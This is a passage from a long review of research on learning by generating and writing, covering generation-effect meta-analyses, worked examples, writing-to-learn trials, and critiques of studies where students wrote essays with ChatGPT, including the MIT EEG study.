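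McCurdy and colleagues disagree, citing experiments in which sixth-graders and college students learned new material better by guessing and then being corrected than by reading it, even when their first guess was wrong. The correction is essential, and Ruth got it from the table.

Freedom to choose the words seems to increase the benefit. McCurdy and colleagues sorted experiments by how tightly the instructions fixed the answer. "Open-cl" with the rule "opposite" leaves almost no choice, while "open" with no rule leaves a great deal. People remembered 53% of what they produced under the tightest instructions and 64% under the loosest. Composing a paragraph allows even more choice, so writers may gain more than students studying word pairs on cards. But people who choose freely can choose memorable words, which is why Slamecka and Graf fixed the answers. McCurdy and colleagues point to a few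 experiments that found the same pattern after controlling for this. The pattern held for recall, but freedom made no clear difference for recognition.

### From words to texts

An article is very different from a list of word pairs. Schindler and Richter looked for experiments that used material more like an article and found 20 studies with 3,551 participants. In each experiment, one group read a text and the other rebuilt it, usually by filling in missing letters or words or by putting jumbled sentences back in order. The average benefit of rebuilding was 0.41 SD, almost the same as for words.

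Rebuilding a text takes longer than reading it, but the extra time probably doesn't explain why people learn more from rebuilding. The benefit was 0.45 SD when experimenters limited the time for both groups and 0.37 SD when people could take as long as they liked, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Results vary widely around the average, and several studies found no benefit. Part of the reason may be that the right task depends on the text. To learn from a text, a reader has to take in its individual points and see how they fit together. Readers know how stories usually go, so they can connect the events and follow the plot without attending closely to each detail. Filling in missing letters, as in "The f_x cr_pt t_w_rds the h_n", makes them look closely at every word.

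Texts that explain or inform, which psychologists call expository, tend to have the opposite effect. A reader of a passage about a mountain notices its height, its position and the date of the first ascent, but may not see how these facts are related. Missing letters only draw more attention to the separate facts. If the sentences are out of order, however, the reader has to work out which claim depends on which, for example whether a sentence beginning "This is why" belongs after the one about the weather or the one about the route.

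Schindler and Richter found that the results partly fit this account. For expository texts, putting sentences in order brought a benefit of 0.77 SD and filling in letters only 0.23, a difference larger than chance would readily produce. For stories, filling in letters brought the larger benefit, 0.57 SD compared with 0.36 for ordering sentences, but that difference could be due to chance. Although the 0.77 figure rests on just 11 estimates, it is the most interesting of the four for anyone who writes explanations, because the order of sentences shows how the parts of an argument connect.

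The overall figure of 0.41 SD is uncertain. Studies published up to 2000 averaged 0.63 SD, and later ones averaged 0.28. One statistical check for missing small studies lowered the overall benefit to 0.28 SD, but another check found no sign of selective publication. The benefit was only 0.05 SD for texts of more than 900 words, though this average comes from just 12 estimates, and length made no clear difference once Schindler and Richter controlled for other features of the studies. Only nine estimates came from tests a week or two later, and they averaged 0.33 SD. The benefit therefore seems to last beyond the first half-hour, but the evidence for whole texts is much thinner than for words.

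### Rebuilding a text is not composing one

Every learner in these 20 studies ended up with a text that someone else had written. Schindler and Richter included only experiments in which both groups worked with the same text, for much the same reason that Slamecka and Graf kept the words the same. Someone who puts eight sentences in order already has the facts, the reasons and the wording, and only has to find the correct order. A writer working on a hard passage has to decide what is true, which facts matter and what explains them, and may get all of it wrong.

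The 0.41 SD therefore does not estimate how much people gain by writing an article. Writers might gain more, because they do far more of the thinking and choose their own words. They might also gain less, because they can leave out what they do not understand, whereas people putting given sentences in order have to place every one.

The tests also measured memory much more than understanding. Of the 129 estimates that Schindler and Richter collected, 123 came from questions about what the text stated. Only six came from questions that, like Ruth and Daniel's about infections, required learners to go beyond the text, for example by drawing an inference. Those six averaged 0.21 SD, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 0.5 SD. The benefit was 0.60 SD when learners had to write down everything they remembered and 0.27 SD when the test gave them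 hints.

### When difficulty is desirable

Psychologists count producing material among the desirable difficulties, along with spreading study over several sessions, mixing different kinds of examples and testing oneself. A noisy room also makes study harder, but it isn't a desirable difficulty because it gives the student no useful thinking to do.

Schindler and Richter draw on a more exact account of when a difficulty helps. It has to prompt thinking that the later test requires and that neither the material already prompts nor the learner already does unprompted. This explains why readers gain little from putting the sentences of a story in order, since they already connect the events. It also implies that writing helps most when people would otherwise read passively, and helps less when they question a model's explanation as closely as Daniel could have done.

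By the same reasoning, the hard passage should add more understanding than the familiar ones around it. But learners may gain nothing from a difficulty they cannot overcome, and there is good evidence that beginners often face such difficulties.

### When a worked example teaches more

A worked example is a problem printed with its full solution. In many experiments, beginners who study worked examples do better on later problems than beginners who spend the same time trying to solve problems on their own. This seems to contradict the generation effect, since reading solutions helps these beginners more than trying to produce them.

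Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity*, argued that both findings were right but held for different material, depending on how many connected pieces a learner has to hold in mind at once. They count pieces that depend on each other and that the learner has not yet learned to treat as a single unit. To solve x + 5 = 8, a beginner has to keep track of five symbols, notice that 5 is added to x, see that subtracting 5 will remove it, remember to do the same on the other side, and realise that this solves the problem, which makes about nine pieces. Someone who knows algebra sees one familiar equation. A list of foreign words may be long and tedious to learn, but it is simple in this sense because a student can learn each word without thinking about the others.

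In an experiment at a primary school in Chengdu, China, 33 children of about ten spent ten minutes studying 11 formulae for areas, perimeters and surface areas. One group then tried to write the formulae out while the other studied them again. On a test straight afterwards, the group that had tried to write them out scored 0.96 standard deviations higher. This was the generation effect with simple material. The formulae count as simple because a child can memorise each symbol separately.

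Four hours later, the same children worked on the areas of shapes made up of two simpler shapes. A child had to spot a missing line, see that it divided the figure into shapes such as a rhombus and a trapezium, find both areas and add them. Chen and colleagues estimated that this involved about 20 connected pieces of information. One group tried to solve four such problems unaided. The other studied a worked example, solved a similar problem, and then did the same with a second pair. This time the children with the worked examples scored 0.65 SD higher on new problems.

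Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller then gave similar material to 36 pupils of about 13, who had learned all of it roughly a year earlier. They estimated that the shapes involved only about three pieces for these pupils, because each familiar shape and its formula had become a single unit. The older pupils did better with both the formulae and the shapes when they produced the answers themselves. So a worked example that helps a beginner can hinder someone who already knows the method.

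The groups were small, and the children took both tests on the day they studied the material. Nobody measured how much the children had to hold in mind, so the counts of pieces are estimates by researchers who had a hypothesis to test. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *Relations between the worked example and generation effects*, used both immediate and delayed tests and reached the same conclusion. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, argue that other desirable difficulties may also become undesirable when the material has many connected parts.

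Recall could also explain the results of the experiment in Chengdu. The ten-year-olds who wrote out formulae had just studied them, while those who attempted the shapes unaided had never seen a solution and had nothing to recall. The older pupils had met the solutions a year earlier. All three results would follow if producing an answer helps when the learner has at least part of it in memory, which is close to Slamecka and Graf's idea that producing a word is an act of recall. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for a writer, because someone new to a subject usually has both too many pieces to hold in mind and too little to recall.

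Karnofsky's method already allows for this to some extent, since he reads a little before he writes. A writer who has read about the point, knows the terms and is missing one connection resembles the 13-year-olds, and will probably learn more by attempting the passage. If every term is new, the writer is more like the ten-year-olds, and could easily spend an hour on the passage and learn less than from a clear explanation by a textbook or a model. The same person can start an article as a beginner and no longer need the explanation a week later.

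The children who did well with worked examples had to solve a similar problem without help after each one, which took more than agreeing that the solution looked right. Daniel had the example but no similar problem to solve afterward.

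## Writing as a study task in schools and universities

Students writing an essay have to do more than participants in the generation experiments did, because they must decide what to say. Researchers have studied essay assignments since the 1970s, long before students could delegate them to a language model, so the results give some idea of what students could lose by doing so.

### Emig's claim

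Emig (1977), in *Writing as a Mode of Learning*, argued that writing is a "unique" way to learn that talking, listening and reading cannot replace. She listed what successful learning seems to need and matched each item to a feature of writing. Learners need feedback, and writers can reread their own words. Learners need to connect ideas, and writers have to spell out the connections because the reader is usually absent, whereas a speaker can rely on the surroundings. People also learn best at their own pace, and writers can set theirs. Emig quotes Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to give up writing when he lost his sight and refused to use a tape recorder instead, because he would always lag behind the machine or run ahead of it.

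This shows that writing and learning have features in common, but not that one causes the other. A good conversation also provides feedback and connections. Emig had no experiments of her own and ended by asking for some. She warned that writing might not last as a central part of education unless researchers could show what learners lose by not writing.

Emig treated writing as a single activity. Ten years later Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing, which they called knowledge-telling and knowledge-transforming. As Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) summarise the contrast in *Discovery Through Writing*, a knowledge-teller writes points down in the order they come to mind and makes only cosmetic revisions. Linda Flower and John Hayes, who developed a similar theory, described the child's version as "if you can think it, it goes in the paper". A knowledge-transformer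 considers what each point does for the reader, then moves, rewords or drops it, and comes to see the subject differently as a result.

If Bereiter and Scardamalia are right, two students can write equally long essays on the same subject and only one will learn much. When Ruth wrote that the groups "differ in size", she was telling what she half knew. She started transforming that knowledge when she had to work out what the reader needed to know next.

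### Adding writing to lessons

Bangert-Drowns, Hurley and Wilkinson (2004), in *The effects of school-based writing-to-learn interventions on academic achievement*, pooled results from 48 school programmes that used writing to teach a subject. The programmes had a small positive effect on conventional measures such as grades and exam scores. The benefit was larger in programmes that lasted longer and in those with metacognitive prompts, which ask students to write about their own learning, such as what still confuses them. It was smaller in grades 6 to 8 (ages about 11 to 14) and when the assignments were longer.

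The result for longer assignments suggests that more writing does not always mean more learning. However, it comes from comparing different programmes, and teachers who set long assignments may differ from other teachers in many ways. It is consistent with the result for longer programmes if pupils learn more from many short pieces spread over a term than from a few long ones.

The larger review, *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Steve Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020), covers 56 experiments in grades 1 to 12. Pupils who wrote about the material did 0.30 standard deviations better than those in the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who wrote would score higher than about 62% of the pupils who did not.

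Graham and colleagues accepted only experiments that tested pupils beforehand and lost no more than a fifth of them. They also rejected experiments in which the comparison group wrote in order to learn, unless the treatment group spent more time doing so. The 0.30 SD is therefore roughly the gain from adding writing to lessons that lack it. It does not show that writing works better than another demanding way of studying.

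The average gain from writing was similar across subjects and school levels. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, gives gains of 0.31 SD in science, 0.31 in social studies and 0.32 in mathematics. Elementary, middle and high school pupils all gained 0.29 or 0.30. Pupils gained 0.42 SD from writing arguments and 0.34 from writing informational texts, but only seven experiments used arguments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

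Graham and colleagues found no feature of the writing task, the teaching or the test that clearly changed the benefit, and the quality of the experiments made no difference either. The earlier review, by contrast, found that several features mattered. Those earlier patterns may have been due to chance, or the newer review may have been unable to detect real differences, since its 18 middle-school experiments are compatible with a true average benefit anywhere from 0.07 to 0.53 SD. Together, the reviews give teachers good reason to assign some writing but little guidance on what kind.

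### An essay against three other ways to study

*Understanding the cognitive processes involved in writing to learn* (Arnold, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) compared essay writing with other ways of studying the same text. Each of 100 undergraduates used one of four methods to study two astronomy passages of 800 to 950 words each, one on the search for extraterrestrial life and one on solar activity. In *Not All Writing Leads to More Learning*, the psychologist Yana Weinstein sorts the four methods by the useful work each is supposed to involve.

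| Task | Writing | Recalling the passage | Reorganising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | No | No | No |
| Taking notes with the passage in view | Yes | No | No |
| Writing down everything remembered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writing an essay from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The essay writers had to explain the subject to a high school student who had not read the passage, using an introduction, a thesis and supporting details. Two days later everyone took two tests. One was a multiple-choice test of facts and simple inferences. The other consisted of problems, such as working out which of four kinds of solar activity a person without a telescope would be most likely to see, and why.

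Students who worked from memory did better than students who had the passage in front of them. Note-taking was no better than highlighting and took much longer, so putting words on a page was not enough to help. Writing an essay was no better than writing down everything remembered, and it also took much longer. This experiment therefore suggests that all of the essay's benefit came from recalling the material.

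Weinstein's conclusion that the students wasted the extra time they spent on the essays may be too harsh. She describes the differences between the four tasks as not very striking, and an experiment with about 25 students per task could easily miss a modest benefit from reorganising. Among students who wrote from memory, those whose answers looked more like essays scored higher. This could mean that organising the material helped them, or only that better students write better-organised answers.

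Recall does not explain everything either. Weinstein also describes five experiments in which writing a summary was no better than rereading the text, regardless of the length of the text, the kind of test, when students took it, or whether they could look at the text while summarising. If recall were all that mattered, summaries written from memory should have helped. Perhaps they did not because students are bad at picking out the important points, so they practise recalling the wrong things.

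In *Two routes to the same place*, Arnold, Eliseev and colleagues (2021) used the same passages and tests to find out whether it matters if essay writers can see the source. In the larger of two experiments, they randomly assigned 114 undergraduates to keep the passage while writing or to hand it back first. The students who kept it wrote more (371 words against 311), covered more of the content, and got higher marks (3.9 out of 5 against 3.6) from outside readers who did not know about the two groups. But two days later both groups got about 60% on the multiple-choice test and 41% on the problems, even though the students who kept the passage had spent three more minutes reading and writing.

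Arnold and colleagues think the two groups learned in different ways that happened to balance out. Students who can see the passage have more attention free for organising it, while those who cannot see it practise recalling it. The data fit this account but do not prove it. In both groups, students whose essays covered more of the passage tended to score higher on the test, and the link was stronger among those who wrote from memory. In the smaller experiment, 54 students wrote one essay with the passage in view and one from memory. They believed they had learned more with the passage in view, and their scores were slightly higher that way, but the difference could have been due to chance.

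In the same experiment, 54 students took notes instead of writing essays and learned as much as the essay writers. Both groups scored close to 57% on the multiple-choice test and 35% on the problems. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the note-takers did well because they took half of their notes from memory, but those notes were not clearly better than the ones students took with the passage in view. So the advantage of essays over notes, which looked fairly solid in 2017, may depend on details that nobody has identified yet.

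In her doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Processes in Writing-to-Learn*, Peters (2025) repeated part of the 2017 experiment with 78 students, using the passage on solar activity. Essays and plain recall again led to similar scores two days later. Peters then tested whether students need to write anything down. She had 116 people write an essay about a text, write down what they recalled of it, or only think through what they would write. Those who wrote did better on short-answer questions.

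Peters concludes, as Emig did, that writing helps in a way no other medium does. Her experiment supports only the narrower claim that writing beats silent thinking. People who think through an essay can skip the difficult parts without noticing, and people who talk it through can do the same to a lesser extent. In another pair of experiments, Peters compared written with spoken summaries and found that people recognised words from the texts faster after writing. But the gain was in the time they took to perceive a word and press a key, not in deciding whether they remembered it. It is still unclear whether explaining a passage aloud to a friend teaches as much as writing about it.

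### Drafting freely or from an outline

Recalling a passage cannot explain the ideas that Paul Graham says come to him while he writes, since they were not in any passage. Most models of writing assume that a writer retrieves an idea from memory and then finds words for it. The psychologist David Galbraith and his co-author Baaijen argue in *The Work of Writing* (2018) that writers instead form their ideas as they write. They borrow T. S. Eliot's description of writing as a "raid on the inarticulate".

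On this theory, much of what people know is stored as a vast number of connections, as in an artificial neural network, rather than as a list of statements. When a writer starts on a topic, many of these connections become active at once and settle into a rough message, which the writer puts down in a short burst of words. The message only partly matches what the writer knows. The words on the page then set off another round, and the next burst corrects the first or adds to it. For example, someone describing her town might write that the people are friendly, see that this looks wrong, and add "once you have a dog". She had known this for years, well enough to act on it, but had never put it into words.

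Galbraith accepts that writers also learn by rearranging their ideas into a coherent whole, as Bereiter and Scardamalia say, but he argues that this only works on ideas that are already explicit. He therefore expects writers to learn most when they draft freely and then reorganise what they have written. He expects them to learn less when they follow a detailed outline, because each sentence then only has to express an idea they have already chosen.

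Baaijen and Galbraith tested this with 84 students at the University of Groningen, and analysed the results for 78 of them. The students wrote an article for the university newspaper on whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good thing. They first spent ten minutes listing ideas. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend five minutes writing either an outline or one sentence giving their overall opinion. Everyone had half an hour to write the article, while software logged each keystroke. Before and after writing, the students rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal). The change in this rating was the measure of understanding.

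The ratings rose more for students with a one-sentence plan than for students with an outline, once Baaijen and Galbraith allowed for each student's first rating and way of working. Keystrokes showed that some students paused briefly and wrote in short bursts, revising as they went, while others paused for longer and then wrote longer stretches with little revision. The students who wrote in short bursts gained more than the others if they had a one-sentence plan, but less if they had an outline. Students who restructured the article also tended to gain more, whichever plan they had.

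Two experienced writing tutors graded the articles, and across all the students their grades were unrelated to the change in understanding. In the one-sentence group, spontaneous drafting was associated with greater understanding but worse articles. Baaijen and Galbraith think this conflict is built into writing, since a writer who follows a thought wherever it leads cannot arrange it for a reader at the same time. They suggest settling the overall point but not the structure, drafting quickly for oneself, then finding the structure in the draft and revising it for readers. Karnofsky similarly writes down his view long before he feels ready.

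The experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear. The researchers randomly assigned students to outline or not, but did not assign them to type in bursts, so having more new thoughts may have led some students to type that way. All the students wrote on the same topic, and they already had opinions about it. Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper (2014) also found that the usefulness of outlining depended on what the students believed about writing, so an outline may hold back some writers and help others.

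The biggest difficulty is the rating, because it records how much people feel they know. In earlier studies, under some conditions, ratings rose with the number of new ideas people produced after writing, and in Peters's experiments people who gave higher ratings tended to score higher on the tests. But the ratings of Peters's students fell after they wrote about the solar passage from memory, as did those of the people who had to explain zippers. A lower rating may therefore mean only that writers have found a gap in their knowledge, so ratings cannot replace an unaided test.

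The type of task may explain why the ratings moved in different directions. Students giving an opinion about the internet can write whatever comes to mind, while students explaining solar flares from memory soon run into things they have forgotten. In Peters's last experiment, 40 students read two texts and then either wrote an essay combining them or wrote down all they could remember. Students' sense of how much they knew fell only in the group that recalled the texts. Peters takes this as a sign that combining the texts made students rework what they knew, though the groups were very small.

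Peters also had some of her 78 students outline the solar passage and others write a one-sentence plan, and the two groups' test scores did not differ. If outlining does any harm, it may hinder people in working out what they think but not in learning what a source contains. The students in Groningen made their outlines from their own ideas. A writer who follows a model's outline decides even less about what each sentence is for, but these experiments did not test outlines written by a model.

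Galbraith's theory is also limited, because free drafting can bring out what a writer already knows in some form but cannot supply a fact the writer lacks. For the hard passage, Ruth needed the table to supply such a fact.

### Practised writers

In The Transmitter, Requarth reads this research as showing that students learn more by composing a text than by simply studying the same material. That is a fair summary of the classroom reviews, but it slightly overstates the benefit, because students sometimes learn as much from taking notes as from writing an essay, or from rereading as from writing a summary. His main reservation is that the evidence concerns students. He knows of no comparable evidence on working scientists, who have written for years and write about their own research.

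Experienced researchers may benefit less from writing because they may already question a paper and connect it to others as they read. But it is just as plausible that, if knowledge-transforming is what teaches, skilled writers gain more from an essay than beginners, who mostly tell what they know. In the 2017 experiment, students who were better at building a coherent picture of what they read gained more from essays and recall. In the 2021 experiments, students with more of this skill scored higher, but the skill did not affect which kind of essay worked better.

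In Baaijen and Galbraith's data, students who already felt they knew a lot about the topic raised their ratings less than the others did. But better articles went with bigger gains in understanding only among these students. Someone who knows a subject well may therefore clarify it further by working on the text for the reader, which is the part of writing that people are often happiest to leave to a model. The finding concerns only students' self-rated knowledge of one topic, so the experiment is still worth running on practised writers.

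The tasks also differ greatly from what practised writers do. Arnold's students had one short passage that contained everything they needed. Weinstein thinks their extra time on essays was wasted, but she writes to learn herself. She wrote a textbook on programming to learn to program, and she learned how researchers measure mind-wandering by reviewing the methods for a journal. These projects required her to find information and took far longer than the half-hour or so that students typically get in a laboratory. Nobody has compared an author who spends a year on a textbook with one who spends the year studying the subject in some other way.

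Requarth does not think experience helps scientists tell which struggles are useful, because knowing a lot about neuroscience does not make someone good at noticing the state of their own mind. He suggests protecting the training period (first grants, first papers and qualifying exams) because more of the struggle probably matters early on, and he presents this as a cautious bet. Scientists in training are also closer than senior scientists to the students in these experiments, so there is better evidence for protecting the training period than for telling senior scientists to write everything without a language model.

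## Essays written with ChatGPT: the MIT brain study and four other trials

Students in those experiments could not have a language model write their essays. Researchers have since run trials in which some students can, and the most famous comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. In their subtitle, they warn of "cognitive debt", the idea that saving mental effort now may harm a writer later. The experiment measured something much narrower than whether ChatGPT damages thinking, though many news reports presented it as proof of such damage.

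### How the MIT study worked

The researchers randomly divided 54 people from Boston-area universities into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could use a search engine but no AI, and one had to write unaided. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and wrote a new essay in each. They had 20 minutes per essay and chose from prompts taken from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One prompt asked whether our achievements must benefit other people to make us truly happy. After each session, the researchers interviewed the participants about their essays.

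The participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes while they wrote. It recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes at the scalp produced by large numbers of brain cells working in rhythm. Researchers sort these rhythms by speed into bands, such as theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). EEG measures the timing of brain activity very precisely but shows only roughly where in the brain it occurs.

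Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, a statistical measure of how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. They found the strongest and most widespread connectivity in people who wrote unaided, less in those who used a search engine, and the least in those who used ChatGPT. The gap between unaided writers and ChatGPT users was especially large in the theta band and the upper part of the alpha band. They concluded that the brain does less work when people get more help from a tool.

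### What connectivity can show

The recordings are consistent with that conclusion, but also with others. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) points out that lower connectivity may reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lack of motivation. Composing a sentence and reading a chatbot's reply are also different activities, so brain activity should differ between them whether or not the person is learning. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded each essay as one long task. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not separate planning, typing, reading and revising, which they would have needed to do to draw conclusions about composing in particular.

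The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections does not necessarily have less active brains. When Stanković and colleagues applied the same counting to the beta band, the ChatGPT users had more significant connections than the unaided writers. In some bands they also had more than the people with a search engine. Overall, connectivity decreased as writers used more help from tools, but this was not true in every band.

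Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests of how the 992 directed pairs formed by 32 electrodes differed between groups and sessions. At the usual threshold for significance, about one in 20 tests on pure noise gives a false alarm, so 1,000 such tests would produce about 50 "significant" connections. Researchers can apply a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the results they report. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they applied one "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they do not give the level they set. Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper whether the correction covered all the tests or how the 1,000 had been chosen.

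The MIT study's small groups also make its findings less reliable. Stanković and colleagues calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers more often aim for an 80% chance, which under the same assumptions would require about 100 participants, still nearly twice the number who took part. A small study can miss real effects, and the effects it does detect tend to look larger than they are, because an effect has to look large in a small sample to reach statistical significance. Some of the analyses by essay topic compared only two to four essays per group.

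The groups' brain activity probably did differ. But a writer can learn little from the size or location of that difference about what he loses by delegating, and EEG does not directly measure what anyone remembered.

### Quoting the essay and feeling like its author

The interviews are more useful. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and the unaided writers felt the most.

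A gap of 15 against 2 is too large to blame on chance, even with groups this small, but its meaning is disputed. Stanković and colleagues note that a chatbot's sentences may be more complicated and so harder to repeat word for word, and that the MIT paper does not explain in enough detail how the researchers matched quotations to essays. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning, since a person can forget the wording of an argument and still remember the argument. The MIT researchers did ask participants what they had argued, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

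People in the search-engine group quoted their essays as well as people who wrote without help. Stanković and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that cognitive debt grows with the amount of help. It also fits the generation effect, because people using a search engine can look up facts but still have to write their own sentences. On this reading, the quoting test measured whether people had composed the text themselves, and its results are weak evidence about the brain.

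Reports of ownership are similarly ambiguous. People who say an essay isn't fully theirs may be reporting a loss of control, or accurately describing who wrote it.

Time pressure probably enlarged all these differences. Participants said they were short of time, and someone with 20 minutes, a chatbot and an essay that counts for nothing has little reason not to paste in the chatbot's text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that other sceptics also objected to the low stakes. A blogger who spends three evenings on a post to understand its subject is in a very different position. The results therefore describe hurried writers on an assigned topic, who are common, but not writers like Karnofsky.

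### The fourth session

Some months after the start, 18 of the 54 participants came back for a fourth session. Nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided used ChatGPT. Nobody from the search-engine group took part. Each person wrote on a topic from one of their earlier essays.

The fourth session of the MIT study comes closest to testing the idea of "cognitive debt", which predicts that people who have relied on ChatGPT for months will do worse without it. Kosmyna and colleagues found reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which they describe as under-engagement, in ChatGPT users who switched to writing unaided. People who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT remembered more and had patterns of brain activity like those of search-engine users.

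The comparison's main gap is that no group wrote unaided in all four sessions. The nine former ChatGPT users were writing without help in the laboratory for the first time in the fourth session, while the unaided writers had already done so three times. A weaker signal might reflect cognitive debt, or it might reflect less practice. Returning to an old topic is also a problem, because people may work differently on a topic they have already thought about, whatever tool they used. Stanković and colleagues recommend control groups that keep the same tool and write on a familiar prompt.

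With nine people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of half a standard deviation. The reporting is also inconsistent. In the results section, the people who had moved from ChatGPT to no tool quoted more accurately than those who had moved the other way, but in the discussion they quoted less accurately. A figure also refers to a group that went from no tool to the search engine, though the design included no such group. Errors like these are common in a first draft of 206 pages, and the authors may correct them. Until they do, the fourth session justifies a proper trial of the debt idea but provides very little evidence for it.

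### "Brain rot" and the authors' reply

A week after the paper appeared, Time magazine reported the findings under the headline *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025), although the researchers had not measured critical thinking skills. Other outlets went further. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answered "No!" to the question of whether language models make people "dumber", and asked journalists not to write "brain rot", "harm", "damage" or "terrifying findings". Kosmyna told the Inquirer that the study was limited in scope and did not set out to measure whether ChatGPT makes people stupid.

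The headlines were wrong, though the paper gave them some encouragement. Its abstract reports that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", and the phrase "cognitive debt" in its title implies a loss. In the FAQ, Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote that they had released the paper before peer review to get wider feedback quickly, and that they expected other groups to test the question with other people and tasks. Their next study is about "vibe coding", which means making software by telling a model what one wants. Kosmyna told IBM that it had found some of the same trends.

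For anyone who writes in order to learn, the study's main limitation is that it didn't ask participants to learn a subject. They gave their opinions about happiness or loyalty, with no source to understand, and nobody tested what they knew before or after. Stanković and colleagues found no strong evidence in the study that using ChatGPT lowers performance, but the study cannot show that ChatGPT protects learning either.

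### A better essay and no detectable gain in knowledge

Researchers randomly assigned 117 university students to do a writing task with ChatGPT, a human expert, software that analyses writing, or no extra support. They scored how much the essays improved and tested what the students had learned about the subject and whether they could transfer it to a new setting. They also logged what the students did while they worked.

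The ChatGPT group improved its essays more than any other group, including the one with a human expert. But the four groups did not differ significantly in how much knowledge they gained, how well they transferred it, or how motivated they were afterwards. The ChatGPT group's greater improvement was therefore not simply a result of students enjoying the work more and trying harder. The researchers found from the logs that students with different kinds of support had worked in different ways. They suggested that ChatGPT may encourage "metacognitive laziness", in which learners depend on the tool and stop planning and checking their own work.

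The trial illustrates the gap between performance and learning. Judging by the essays alone, ChatGPT would seem to have taught the students most, but the test results don't support that. The scores don't establish the suggestion about laziness either. If the students with ChatGPT had stopped thinking, and the thinking was what taught them, they should have learned less than the others, but no such loss showed up. Either the laziness did not matter much for this task, or the trial was too small to detect the harm.

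The trial of 117 students may well have been too small to detect a modest effect. Its four groups had about 29 students each, and with two groups of that size, chance differences in who is assigned to each typically shift the gap between their averages by about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD). The data therefore fit any true difference within roughly 0.5 SD of the one observed. If the ChatGPT group scored about the same as the group without help, the trial rules out a loss of, say, 0.8 SD, which would be a very large loss in a classroom, but it does not rule out a loss or gain of 0.3 SD.

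That range covers most of the plausible effects, including the average gains from adding writing to lessons and from rebuilding a text. ChatGPT could therefore have eliminated a benefit of either size without the trial finding a significant difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 SD, a trial comparing ChatGPT with one alternative needs about 350 people, 175 in each group. A good pretest of students' knowledge would reduce that number, though not to 29, by accounting for some of the existing differences between students.

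Another reason for caution is that students helped by a human expert did not learn significantly more than students who had no help, though personal help from an expert ought to teach them something. Perhaps one session is too short for any support to change what students know, or perhaps the test could not detect the change. In either case, a loss from ChatGPT would also be hard to detect with the same test. A fairer assessment needs more people and a more sensitive test of the subject, and a larger experiment at Middlebury College has since provided both.

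### Writing the draft first

A writer can also choose when to use a model. Sean Goedecke advises writing the whole post before showing it to one. There are good reasons to expect this to work. The writer does the composing, so he should get whatever memory benefit it brings, and he finds the gaps in his understanding before the model fills them. If he gets something wrong, the model's comments can supply the correction that makes a wrong guess useful.

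Some of the evidence for drafting first comes from the fourth session of the MIT study, in which nine people wrote with ChatGPT about a topic they had first written about unaided. According to the abstract, they had better recall. But the paper reports this result in two opposite directions, so it is weak evidence.

*Timing Matters* (2025) describes a more direct experiment on order, with 60 people recruited online. Everyone first practised with the same model for five minutes by listing benefits of social media. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups of 30 and asked each person for ideas to support a position on a new topic. One group used the model from the beginning. The other had to think of at least three distinct ideas alone before opening it. Those who started with the model came up with fewer original ideas, felt less confident in their own creativity and took less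 credit for the result. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the second group could not proceed without producing three ideas. Still, the result suggests that people who see a model's ideas first find it harder to move away from them, as Samoilov suspected of writers who choose between a model's three rewordings. The experiment did not test whether anyone knew the topic better afterwards.

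Another way to protect the writer's share of the work is to limit use of the model. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 24 students no model, a model that answered at most three requests in up to 100 words each, or unlimited use. Five of the eight students with limited use would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited use. The researchers measured how much the students felt the essay was theirs, not what they learned.

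The largest of these trials tested comments on a finished draft. The education researcher Jennifer Meyer and her colleagues asked 459 upper-secondary pupils learning English as a foreign language to write an argumentative essay. One group then revised it with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and the other revised it without comments. The pupils who received comments improved their essays by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) more than the others, as scored by software. They also reported more motivation (0.36 SD) and more positive feelings about the task (0.34 SD).

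A gain of 0.19 SD is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with comments improved more than about 58% of the pupils without them. With some 230 pupils in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to a little under 0.4 SD. But the comments cost almost nothing, so the result is encouraging for the many classrooms where pupils would otherwise get no feedback because teachers do not have time to comment on every draft.

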